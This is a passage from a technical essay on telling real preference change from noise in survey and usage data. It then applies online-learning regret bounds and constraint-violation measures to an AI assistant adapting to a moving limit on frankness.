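A third answer helps to separate a lasting change from a passing one. Take people with fixed views whose first two answers conflict. The mistake is equally likely to be in the first answer or the second. If the second answer was correct, the third matches it with probability $1-e$, and if the second was the mistake, the third repeats it with probability $e$. The chance that the third answer matches the second is therefore

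$$\tfrac12(1-e) + \tfrac12 e = \tfrac12,$$

whatever the error rate. If more than half of those who switched keep their new answer, some of them have changed their minds for good.

Kiley and Vaisey used this reasoning in their study of 183 survey questions, which Americans answered three times at intervals of about two years. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of these kept the new answer in the third. If everyone's views had been fixed, about 129 would have kept it. Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference, about 18 people, as the evidence of lasting change.

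This understates the number, because people who changed for good should not be among those expected to split evenly. If $x$ people changed for good and the rest split evenly, then

$$x + \frac{257 - x}{2} = 147, \qquad x = 37.$$

That is still only 1.6% of respondents, and one in seven of those who switched.

To treat all 183 questions in the same way, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer $y_3$ from the first two:

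$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1].$$

If people hold fixed views, both earlier answers are equally informative and $\varphi$ is 0.5. If people keep updating, only the latest answer matters and $\varphi$ approaches 1. For most questions $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. All six questions about gay rights showed signs of lasting change, which fits the rapid change in American opinion during those years.

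The highest value, 0.95, came from a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, among people whose first and second interviews took place before and after a change of president. These people may have applied the same standards to a different administration. Similarly, users' ratings of an assistant can change when the model changes, even if their standards stay the same.

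If everyone's answer shifts by the same amount, the constant $\alpha$ absorbs the shift and $\varphi$ does not change. A low $\varphi$ therefore means that individuals rarely change their position relative to others, but a norm they all share could still be drifting.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) found a similar pattern with a second method, which compared models of all three answers instead of predicting only the last. Vaisey and Kiley analysed each group of respondents separately, giving 536 combinations of question and group. The fixed-views model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home favoured updating in every group. The gun question is a useful check on the method because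 a gun usually stays in the house once someone buys it, and the method detected this lasting change.

Lersch's reply, *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys that ran for up to 36 years. Lersch fitted a separate straight-line trend to each person's answers and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But the changes were small, averaging 0.07 standard deviations over ten years according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*.

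They also argue that the two sides mostly agree on the facts, and that the useful question is how much people change. They divided the variation in answers to 609 survey questions from five countries into three parts. Stable differences between people typically made up 55% to 70%, lasting change within people 3% to 8%, and temporary fluctuation and error 22% to 37%. The method can underestimate lasting change because it models change as a straight line, which fits a sudden switch badly, and counts the part the line misses as fluctuation. Even so, most of the variation in one person's answers over time seems not to last.

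An assistant should expect most contradictions between a user's answers to come from error rather than a change of mind. If a user misstates their view in 10% of answers and has a 1% chance of having changed it since they last answered, only about 4% of their contradictions reflect a changed view.

### Purchases, reviews and repeated chats

Change is harder to distinguish from chance in shopping data than in surveys, because researchers can repeat a survey question word for word, while a shopping site records only what a customer happens to buy or review next. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a recommender built for changing tastes, divides each Amazon customer's history into periods. It measures how far the mix of product categories shifts, how much the average rating varies and how many items are new to that customer. It concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern.

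A fixed taste would produce some of the same results. If a reader likes crime novels and romances equally and picks four books at random in each period, the mix will differ between periods 73% of the time. Every book the reader hasn't bought before also counts as new. And because *MEMOIR* labels the top quarter of customers "high drift", it would have a high-drift group even if nobody's taste had changed.

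*WASP* (2026), which presents a way to keep updating a personalised language model, compares texts that the same person wrote at different times. On a measure of similarity where identical texts score 1, texts written less than a week apart averaged 0.488, and texts written one to four weeks apart averaged 0.469. A model also predicted a user's writing better with that user's most recent texts than with the oldest ones. In one of the two datasets, the oldest texts were barely more useful than a stranger's. Constant noise would not produce this decline, so something about these users changed. It may not have been their preferences, though, because someone who reviews a tent in June and a heater in December writes different things with the same tastes.

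Researchers can ask chatbot users about their preferences directly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions found it more competent and useful each time, and felt closer to it. Random errors tend to cancel out across many people, so they don't explain a steady rise in the average. But the participants may have learned what the chatbot could do without changing what they wanted from it.

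Such shifts may not last. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had just shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. The researchers note that participants made this choice right after the conversation, so the effect might have worn off quickly. They therefore worked with OpenAI on a further experiment in which people talked to an AI every day for a month.

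*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems keep up with changing preferences, collected data that come closer to what the noise calculation requires. In seven surveys over 13 weeks, 160 people rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Random error should be about the same whether two ratings are two weeks or three months apart, so any extra disagreement over the longer interval suggests that people's preferences changed.

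### What choices cannot reveal

Even when a change is real, a system may not be right to follow it. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a judgement that matures through experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. They argue that an AI system would ideally adapt only to the legitimate changes.

Their results show how hard it is to apply this distinction. Many participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were tired and looking for a shortcut, their earlier, more careful choices are the better guide. If they had worked out through practice what mattered to them, the later choices are better. The participants who kept weighing many features are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a settled view yet, or they may think that a decision about someone's life deserves that much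 thought.

More choices would not necessarily help. Suppose Ann reads about transplants and concludes that the kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life. Ben gets bored with the survey and starts looking only at years of life to save effort. From then on, both choose the same patient in every pair. A method that receives only their choices must treat the two changes alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

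Choices can still rule out some explanations. If an answer reverts in the next session, the change did not last. If someone keeps alternating between two answers, they may have no preference to detect. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who sees two patients as equally deserving can pick either one on different days and still follow a consistent policy. In the noise calculation, such a person has $e = 0.5$ and contradicts themselves half the time, without having made a mistake or changed their mind. But a lasting change is not necessarily legitimate, because Ben's shortcut may last as long as Ann's conviction.

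Giving recent choices more weight suits a legitimate change of mind, while random noise calls for training methods that tolerate errors. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. But the reasons people give can be unreliable too. Participants who had finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched choices least well among those with the most stable answers, though the difference between groups was barely significant. These participants said they considered more features than they appeared to use.

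Another suggestion is to show people where they have contradicted themselves. An assistant could do this during a conversation by reminding the user who objected on Thursday that they had accepted a similar comment on Monday, and asking which reaction it should go by.

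## Regret against a target that moves

An assistant that adjusts to every reaction makes different mistakes from one that waits for more evidence. In online learning theory, both kinds of mistake count toward regret, which is the assistant's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark.

The basic results have no separate constraint, so the loss has to represent the limit. In the frankness example, let the loss be $f_t(x) = |x - c_t|$, the distance between the assistant's frankness $x$ and the limit $c_t$. This loss treats falling short of the limit, which is unhelpful, the same as exceeding it, which gives offence. Counting violations separately requires more complex methods, but this simpler loss is enough to show the difficulty of following a moving target.

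### Why a fixed benchmark is too easy

The oldest benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. Static regret is the system's total loss minus the loss of that action:

$$\text{static regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Suppose the limit stays at 0.7 for 500 rounds and then at 0.4 for another 500. An assistant that always chooses 0.55 is too guarded by 0.15 in each round of the first half and too blunt by 0.15 in each round of the second, so it loses 150 in total. Its static regret is still zero, because no fixed level would have lost less. The follower, which plays the previous round's limit, loses only 0.3, in the round when the limit drops.

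Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give a similar example with curved losses. The losses change once, halfway through, and the best fixed action is wrong in every round. Over $T$ rounds, its total loss is $T/4$ higher than that of a benchmark that changes its action when the losses change.

Dynamic regret allows the benchmark to change its action every round. For any sequence of actions $u_1, \dots, u_T$,

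$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t).$$

The assistant at 0.55 has a dynamic regret of 150 after 1,000 rounds, measured against the sequence that is always at the limit. If the norm kept alternating between long spells at 0.7 and 0.4, the assistant's regret would grow by 0.15 a round. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

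Many papers credit the definition to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces it to earlier work by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth.

### Three measures of movement

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low against every sequence, so the guarantees depend on how much the target moves. The path length adds up the distances that the benchmark's action travels:

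$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|.$$

The variation budget limits how much the loss functions themselves change. It takes the largest change at any action, whether or not anyone would choose that action:

$$V_T \ge \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)|.$$

The number of switches is the number of rounds in which the benchmark's action changes by any amount. One fall of 0.3 in the limit and 300 falls of 0.001 both have a path length of 0.3, but the first is one switch and the second is 300. No move can be longer than the diameter $D$, so a benchmark that switches $m$ times has a path length of at most $mD$.

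In the frankness example, moving the limit by 0.1 moves the best action by 0.1 and changes the loss by at most 0.1, so path length and total variation are equal. But in general, either can grow in proportion to $T$ while the other stays bounded, as Si Salem (2026) notes in *Bandits in Flux*.

The path can be long even when the total variation is small. Suppose people hardly care how frank the assistant is, but their slight preference reverses every round. Let the loss be $x/T$ in odd rounds and $-x/T$ in even rounds. The best action alternates between 0 and 1, so the path length is $T-1$. The loss changes by at most $2/T$ from one round to the next, so the total variation is below 2. Tracking the best action would be pointless here, because a wrong action adds almost nothing to the loss.

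For the opposite case, suppose the limit stays at 0.5 but people mind a mistake twice as much in every second round. The loss then alternates between $|x - 0.5|$ and $2|x - 0.5|$. The best action is always 0.5, so the path length is zero and an assistant at 0.5 never has to change its action. The total variation is still about $T/2$, because the loss at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ changes by 0.5 every round.

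### Small steps towards the target

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied decisions that someone must make before learning their cost, such as what a farm should produce before anyone knows what the crop will be worth. The standard algorithm for such problems is online gradient descent. After each round, the system moves a short way in the direction that would have reduced its loss:

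$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\left[x_t - \eta \nabla f_t(x_t)\right].$$

Here $\nabla f_t(x_t)$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the chosen action, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the step leaves the allowed set $\mathcal{X}$, the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{X}}$ moves the action to the nearest point in the set.

In the frankness example, the slope is $+1$ above the limit and $-1$ below it. The assistant lowers its frankness by $\eta$ after being too blunt and raises it by $\eta$ after being too guarded. Suppose the limit drops from 0.7 to 0.4. With a step of 0.01, the assistant takes 30 rounds to reach the new limit and loses 4.65 on the way. With a step of 0.1, it takes three rounds and loses 0.6. But with either step, it then keeps moving back and forth across the limit, with an average error of about half a step. Over the next thousand rounds, it loses about 5 with the small step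 and about 50 with the large one.

The general bound has the same trade-off. Let $G$ be the largest slope, as before. Projection never takes the action further from $u_t$, and convexity relates the slope to the loss, so

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t) \le \frac{\|x_t - u_t\|^2 - \|x_{t+1} - u_t\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

If the benchmark stands still, the distances cancel when added over all rounds, apart from the first and the last, and leave at most $D^2/2\eta$. If the benchmark moves by a distance $d$, the squared distance to it grows by at most $2Dd$, which adds $Dd/\eta$. Altogether,

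$$\text{dynamic regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{D P_T}{\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

With the usual step size, $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, this bound becomes $G\sqrt{T}\,(D + P_T)$, which is Zinkevich's bound of order $\sqrt{T}(1+P_T)$ apart from constants. It is sublinear only if the path length $P_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds with $G = D = 1$, a path length of 1,000 pushes the bound above a million, which makes it useless because the assistant cannot lose more than 1 per round.

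Someone who knew the path length in advance could choose a larger step and reduce the bound to

$$G\sqrt{T(D^2 + 2DP_T)},$$

which has order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. This is sublinear whenever the path length is. But nobody knows beforehand how far a norm will move.

### Starting afresh every W rounds

Besbes and colleagues take an algorithm that has low static regret and restart it at fixed intervals. The algorithm discards what it has learned at each restart, so old evidence cannot affect its choices for long.

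Let each batch last $W$ rounds. Within a batch, gradient descent has a static regret of about $\sqrt{W}$, leaving out constants. There are $T/W$ batches, so relearning costs about

$$\frac{T}{W} \times \sqrt{W} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

The best fixed action for a batch also becomes stale as the losses change. Let $V_j$ be the variation within batch $j$, let $x^*$ be the best action in its first round, $s$, and let $x_t^*$ be the best action in a later round $t$. No loss changes by more than $V_j$ during the batch, so

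$$f_t(x^*) \le f_s(x^*) + V_j \le f_s(x_t^*) + V_j \le f_t(x_t^*) + 2V_j.$$

The middle step holds because $x^*$ was the best action in round $s$. An assistant that kept $x^*$ for the whole batch would therefore lose at most $2V_j$ more per round than the moving benchmark, or $2WV_j$ over the batch. Summed over all batches, the loss from staleness is at most $2WV_T$.

Longer batches reduce the cost of relearning but increase staleness. Without constants, the two are equal when

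$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} = W V_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3},$$

and each then comes to $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Over a million rounds with $V_T = 10$, the system should restart about every 2,150 rounds. Its regret is then of order 21,500, which averages about 2% of the largest possible loss per round. If $V_T = 1{,}000$, it should restart every 100 rounds, and the average rises to 10%. A hundred times as much variation makes the average only about five times as large. Including the constants that Besbes and colleagues prove makes both bounds seven times as large in the frankness example, at 15% and 70%.

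A restarted system need not return to its original action. Besbes and colleagues also allow each batch to begin one gradient step from the last action of the previous batch. If the step size is the same in every batch, the restarts then have no effect, and the method is ordinary gradient descent with a larger step than usual. In the frankness example, the step would be about 0.011 for $V_T = 10$ and 0.05 for $V_T = 1{,}000$. The method can keep following changes because its step doesn't shrink. A common step size for stable problems is $1/\sqrt{t}$, which falls to 0.001 by the millionth round. A drop of 0.3 in the limit would then take 300 rounds to follow, compared with about three at round 100.

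The method's weakness is that someone must estimate $V_T$ beforehand. Suppose the operator plans for a variation of 10 and the true figure is 1,000. Batches of 2,150 rounds then allow over two million in regret from staleness, so the guarantee is empty. Overestimating is less harmful. An operator who plans for 1,000 when the true figure is 10 relearns every 100 rounds, and average regret is about 10% instead of 2%. Si Salem similarly objects that fixed schedules for forgetting can fail when change is irregular or its rate is unknown. A system could instead restart when an alarm detects a change, but then the guarantee depends on the alarm.

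### What no algorithm can avoid

Suppose a coin toss in each round sets the limit at 0.4 or 0.7. Whatever level the assistant chooses, its expected loss is at least 0.15, because the two possible limits are 0.3 apart. A benchmark set using the result of each toss has no loss, so the assistant's expected regret grows by at least 0.15 a round, however much experience it has. Besbes and colleagues prove more generally that if variation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the worst-case regret of every algorithm.

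They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by more than a constant factor when it receives only noisy information about slopes. In the proof, an opponent divides the rounds into batches and tosses a coin before each batch to choose between two nearly flat loss functions. Their best actions lie on opposite sides of the range, but the functions are so similar that, with the noise, the system still has a substantial chance of confusing them at the end of a batch. The opponent then tosses the coin again, so what the system learned about the old function doesn't help it with the new one.

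For path length, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. Their benchmark stays still within each of $P_T/D$ blocks and moves only between them. An opponent can force a static regret of $\tfrac12 GD\sqrt{L}$ in a block of $L$ rounds. With $L = TD/P_T$, the blocks add up to

$$\frac{P_T}{D} \times \frac{GD}{2}\sqrt{\frac{TD}{P_T}} = \frac{G}{2}\sqrt{TDP_T}.$$

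A follower that learns the exact limit after every round can do better than this bound. In the frankness example, its total loss is just the path length, which might be 10 in a million rounds. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the opponent in the proof can vary the losses from round to round even while the benchmark stays the same. Real users do something similar when they react inconsistently to comments near the limit of what they accept. The follower then adjusts to the inconsistency as well as to changes in the norm.

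The lower bounds matter most for a norm that keeps moving at a steady pace. If variation per round is a constant $v$, then $V_T = vT$, and the restart bound gives an average of

$$\frac{(vT)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{T} = v^{1/3}.$$

Average regret therefore does not depend on the number of rounds. If variation is 10 per million rounds, average regret is about 2% after one million rounds and still about 2% after a hundred million. Halving it would require drift per round to fall to an eighth of its level, or to a quarter if drift is measured by path length instead of variation. Results in which average regret vanishes assume that change becomes rarer or smaller as the system runs, and the survey evidence gives no reason to expect that of social norms.

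Drift per round falls if the system has more conversations in the same time. If the limit on frankness falls by 0.0028 a year, as estimated earlier, the restart formula gives a batch of about 26 days and an average regret of 0.02% for an assistant with a million conversations a day. For one with a thousand a day, it gives 257 days and 0.2%. These figures leave out constants, and they are too low if the norm went up and down between the surveys. Still, slow drift in manners should add little to a busy assistant's regret, provided its feedback is informative.

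These bounds describe the worst case, and real norms have no opponent choosing them. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, show how several algorithms can do better when slopes change gradually, both between neighbouring actions and between rounds. Their bound depends on gradient variation, the sum of squared changes in slope from each round to the next. This takes the place of $T$ under the square root:

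$$\sqrt{(1 + P_T + \text{gradient variation})(1 + P_T)}.$$

If path length and gradient variation are both 10 over a million rounds, the bound is about 15, compared with 3,300 for $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, again ignoring constants. An assistant that learns from single conversations would probably gain much less. Two users who disagree about the same comment produce opposite gradients, so gradient variation is large even if the norm doesn't change.

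### Running several step sizes at once

The best step size depends on a path length that nobody knows. Ader, a method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids choosing one by running several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before. Because the step sizes double, a few copies cover every possible path length. For a million rounds, Ader needs 11 copies, with step sizes from about 0.002 to 1.9 when $G = D = 1$.

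The system plays a weighted average of the actions that the copies propose. After each round it updates the weight $w_i$ of copy $i$ according to that copy's loss $\ell_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{-\alpha \ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\alpha \ell_j}},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how fast the weights change. While the norm is stable, copies with small steps lose less and gain weight. When it moves a lot, copies with larger steps gain.

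The improved version of Ader measures the slope of the loss only at the action it took and uses that slope to score and update every copy. This suits an assistant, which can't try 11 levels of frankness in one conversation to find out which the user would have preferred. One slope is enough because a convex loss never falls below its tangent at the chosen action. Regret measured along these tangents is therefore at least as large as the true regret, so an upper bound on it also bounds the true regret.

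The total regret has order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, which matches the lower bound. The next table gives the proved limits on average regret for the frankness example over a million rounds, as percentages of the largest possible loss. In this example, path length and variation are equal.

| Method | Total movement 10 | Total movement 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, usual step | 1.1% | No guarantee |
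| Gradient descent, path length known | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Restarts, variation known | 15% | 70% |
| Ader, path length unknown | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Not knowing the path length increases the guaranteed regret by at most a factor of about two. The restart figures are much higher partly because the restart bound must also cover nearly flat losses, where the best action can move a long way even when the losses change little.

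Orabona, who presents a simpler version of Ader, writes that combining learners this way solves essentially all problems of choosing step sizes when the set of actions is bounded, at least in theory. Ader still needs to know the number of rounds and the bounds $G$ and $D$. Its weights also change slowly, so it can perform badly for a long time after a shock even if its total regret is low. With the published setting for a million rounds, a copy that loses 0.3 less per round than another needs about 2,400 rounds to increase its relative weight by a factor of 2.7.

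### Whether to compete with an all-knowing benchmark

Much of the literature compares the system with the best action in each separate round. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic and leads to overfitting, or treating random variation as a pattern. Suppose the norm is steady, with a limit of 0.7 in 80% of conversations and 0.4 in the other 20%, which occur at random. An assistant that stays at 0.7 loses 0.06 per round on average. The follower loses 0.096 because it reacts to every exception one round late. The round-by-round benchmark loses nothing, but only because it assumes advance knowledge of each user's reaction, which no real system could have.

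Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for every benchmark sequence at once. Whoever evaluates the system can choose the most informative sequence afterwards:

$$\text{total loss} \le \min_{u_1, \dots, u_T} \left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t) + \text{regret bound for that sequence}\right].$$

Ader's bound grows with the path length of the comparison sequence, so it is weak for a sequence that follows every exception, even though that sequence has no loss. Over a million rounds of the 80–20 example, its path length is about 96,000 and the bound is about 660,000, which limits the algorithm's average loss only to about 66%. A sequence that stays at 0.7 loses 60,000, but its path length is zero, so the bound adds only about 4,500. Comparing the same run with this sequence therefore guarantees an average loss of at most about 6.5%.

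Another approach compares the system with a fixed action over every stretch of consecutive rounds, not only the whole run. Strongly adaptive regret is the largest static regret over any stretch of a given length $\tau$. This measure would reveal the error of the assistant at 0.55, since a fixed action would have been exactly right within either half of its 1,000 rounds. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) describes an algorithm that keeps this regret to order $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$ and also has a nearly optimal bound on dynamic regret. It runs copies of gradient descent on stretches of different lengths, with larger steps for shorter stretches. When a stretch ends, a new copy starts from the action the old one had reached.

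This guarantee limits how long the system can do badly after a shock. Leaving out constants, the bound on average regret over any 10,000 consecutive rounds in a million is about 4%. Over 100 rounds it is 37%, which is weak because 100 reactions are too few to distinguish a new norm from a run of unusual users. Orabona shows that such a guarantee also covers benchmarks that switch occasionally. With $m$ switches, the bound on total regret has order $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

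For an assistant, a benchmark that moves as fast as the norm is more sensible than one set with advance knowledge of every reaction. But the choice depends on why reactions differ. If the 20% in the example are ordinary users on a bad day, staying at 0.7 is right. If they are a group who always find that level too blunt, the assistant offends the same people every time, and none of that offense adds to its regret against a benchmark fixed at 0.7.

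## What counts as breaking a moving limit

Researchers have several ways to measure violations, and these can give very different results for the same run.

### Three ways to add up violations

From the constraint values $g_t(x_t)$, positive above the limit and negative below it, Aggarwal defines three totals:

$$\text{terminal violation} = \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t)\Big\},$$

$$\text{budget violation} = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_{1 \le s \le e \le T} \sum_{t=s}^{e} g_t(x_t)\Big\},$$

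$$\text{hard violation} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\ g_t(x_t)\}.$$

Terminal violation is the total over all rounds, so restraint in any round can offset excess in any other. Budget violation is the largest total over any run of consecutive rounds. Restraint still offsets excess within a run, but early restraint cannot cancel out a later excess, because the run may start after the restraint. Under hard violation, restraint never offsets excess.

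Suppose the constraint values alternate between −1 and +1 for an even number of rounds $T$. Then the terminal violation is 0, the budget violation is 1 and the hard violation is $T/2$. Terminal violation is never larger than budget violation, which is never larger than hard violation. All three are equal if the system is never below the limit.

In practical terms, the budget violation is the smallest battery capacity that would cover all of the system's overspending. The battery starts full, drains when the system overspends and recharges when it underspends, but never beyond full.

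Sarkar and Sinha use "cumulative constraint violation" to mean hard violation, while other papers use it for a sum in which restraint in some rounds offsets violations in others. Over a long run, a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on hard violation rules out the alternating sequence, in which the system breaks the norm in half of all rounds. The same bound on a sum with offsets allows it.

### Which norms allow offsetting

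Only hard violation suits a limit on frankness, because extra politeness to one user does not cancel an insult to another. Suppose an assistant exceeds the limit by 0.3 with every eleventh user and stays 0.03 below it with the other ten. Its budget violation is 0.3 however long it runs, because the ten conversations below the limit offset each insult. Its hard violation grows by 0.3 with each insult and reaches 300 after 11,000 conversations.

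A quota can work differently. If a user accepts about five interruptions a day from an assistant, seven on a busy day may be fine if the next day brings three. Hard violation would still count the busy day as a violation. Terminal violation is too lenient, because it would allow 364 days of silence followed by 1,825 interruptions on the last day of the year. Budget violation would record that last day as 1,820 interruptions over budget.

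The surveys of everyday manners described earlier did not test whether people average in this way, letting restraint on one occasion make up for excess on another. Without such evidence, hard violation is the safer choice for norms about how to treat people. Using budget violation for these norms requires a reason to think that the person who bears the excess also benefits from the restraint.

### What hard violation hides

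Hard violation adds up the amounts by which the limit is exceeded. Exceeding it by 0.001 in each of a million rounds gives a total of 1,000, and so does exceeding it by 1 in each of a thousand rounds. In the frankness example, an excess of 1 means holding nothing back from someone who accepts no criticism, while nobody would notice an excess of 0.001. A guarantee that hard violation grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ allows either pattern, since $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$ is 1,000.

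Other totals separate the two cases, but they disagree about which is worse:

| Pattern over a million rounds | Hard violation | Number of breaches | Sum of squared excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 too high every time | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 too high in a thousand rounds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Counting breaches suits a rule where any breach is serious, such as a ban on revealing someone's medical records, while squaring the size of each excess is better for a norm where people forgive small ones. Squared excesses are also easier to handle mathematically, because they stay convex if the constraint is convex, whereas a count jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit.

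The total also depends on the units. The functions $g_t$ and $10g_t$ define the same acceptable actions, but the second gives ten times the violation. A developer who reports a violation of 1,000 therefore has to explain what an excess of 1 means to the people affected. None of these totals shows whether a thousand breaches affected a thousand users or just one.

### A benchmark that no system can match

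Regret should be measured against a benchmark that also obeys the limits, since an assistant can always gain usefulness by ignoring them. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no system can in general match the best fixed behaviour that stays within the limit on average. This benchmark seems fair when the system itself only has to stay within the limit on average.

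Their counterexample is a small game, restated here with the assistant as the player. In each round, the audience is either tolerant or strict, and the assistant chooses between a frank and a guarded comment without knowing which audience it faces.

| | Tolerant audience | Strict audience |
|---|---|---|
| Frank comment | Usefulness 1, constraint −1 | Usefulness 1, constraint +1 |
| Guarded comment | Usefulness 0, constraint −1 | Usefulness −1, constraint −1 |

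If at most half the audiences turn out to be strict, a benchmark that is always frank stays within the limit on average and earns 1 per round. An opponent who chooses the audiences can exploit this by repeating two steps:

1. Send strict audiences until the assistant has been frank in no more than three quarters of all rounds so far.
2. Send tolerant audiences for as many rounds as step 1 lasted.

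Suppose the assistant makes 300 frank comments to strict audiences and then, because it is far over the limit, 100 guarded ones. It has been frank in three quarters of the 400 rounds, so the opponent sends 400 tolerant audiences. Even if the assistant is frank with all of them, its total usefulness is $300 - 100 + 400 = 600$. The benchmark earns 800, and its 400 rounds of restraint cancel its 400 excesses.

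In hindsight, the assistant would have done better to be frank throughout, but it could not have known that. Had it stayed frank, the opponent would have kept sending strict audiences, and the average constraint value would have stayed above 0.5. Any assistant that respects the limit in the long run must therefore become guarded at some point, and the opponent then stops sending strict audiences.

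The same thing happens in every cycle. Let $n'$ be the round in which the latest strict spell ends and $n$ the round in which the following tolerant spell ends. The tolerant spell is no longer than $n'$, so $n' \ge n/2$. The number of frank comments by round $n$ is then at most

$$\tfrac34 n' + (n - n') = n - \tfrac14 n' \le \tfrac78 n.$$

Guarded comments never earn more than 0, so the assistant averages at most 7/8, while the benchmark averages 1. Regret is at least $n/8$ at the end of each cycle, so it is not sublinear.

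Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, trace the problem to a difference in timing. A system has to control its violations at every point because it does not know what comes next, but the benchmark only has to meet the limit on average by the end. Their account also explains how much a system can achieve. If all 400 strict audiences come first, an assistant that must be within the limit on average when they end can be frank with only half of them. It earns nothing overall from the strict audiences and 400 from the tolerant ones. Mannor and colleagues show that the best average a system can guarantee in this game is $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of strict audiences. At $q = \tfrac12$, that is half of what the benchmark earns.

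The proof depends on an opponent who reacts to the assistant. Gibbs and colleagues study when a person should check an AI system's decisions. They show that a system can match the ideal benchmark in that problem if each round is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. That guarantee does not cover a norm that changes, even if nobody is trying to exploit the assistant.

### Holding the benchmark to a stricter standard

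Later work mostly avoids the impossibility by comparing the system only with actions that are acceptable in every round. This makes the benchmark much weaker. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) ranks three versions, which give very different results for the 800 rounds above:

| The benchmark must stay within the limit | Share of frank comments | Total usefulness |
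|---|---|---|
| On average over the whole run | 100% | 800 |
| On average over its own random choices, in every round | 50% | 200 |
| In every round, without exception | 0% | −400 |

The assistant earned 600, which is 200 less than the most lenient benchmark and 1,000 more than the strictest. The guarded comment is acceptable in every round of this game, with room to spare. The impossibility therefore comes from letting the benchmark average over rounds, not from a lack of acceptable actions.

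A strict benchmark can make a useless assistant look good. Suppose the limit on frankness is 0.1 in one round out of a million and 0.7 in the rest. The best fixed level that is acceptable in every round is 0.1. An assistant that always stays at 0.1 has no regret and no violations, although it could have been seven times as useful in the other 999,999 rounds.

Two papers offer compromises. *Cautious Regret Minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the benchmark to stay within its budget over every window of $K$ rounds. Low regret is still impossible if the window is the whole run of $T$ rounds, but it is possible if $K$ grows more slowly than $T$. A window suits a quota of interruptions, which people might judge by the week. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) keeps the benchmark that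 averages over the whole run but guarantees only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of its reward, where $\rho$ measures how far inside the limits some strategy can stay. If $\rho$ is 0.25, the guarantee is a fifth of the benchmark's reward.

### Whether any behaviour is always acceptable

Comparing with actions that are acceptable in every round only makes sense if there is one. This assumption is called common feasibility:

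$$\text{there is an } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ with } g_t(x) \le 0 \text{ for every } t.$$

Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, show how to cap the number of times a decision maker breaks a limit. In omniprediction, one forecaster publishes predictions that many decision makers use, each with their own goals and limits. Each decision maker starts with a list of possible actions and permanently drops any action that would have broken a limit in the latest round. Every breach removes at least one action from the list, so the number of breaches can't exceed the number of actions, however long the run.

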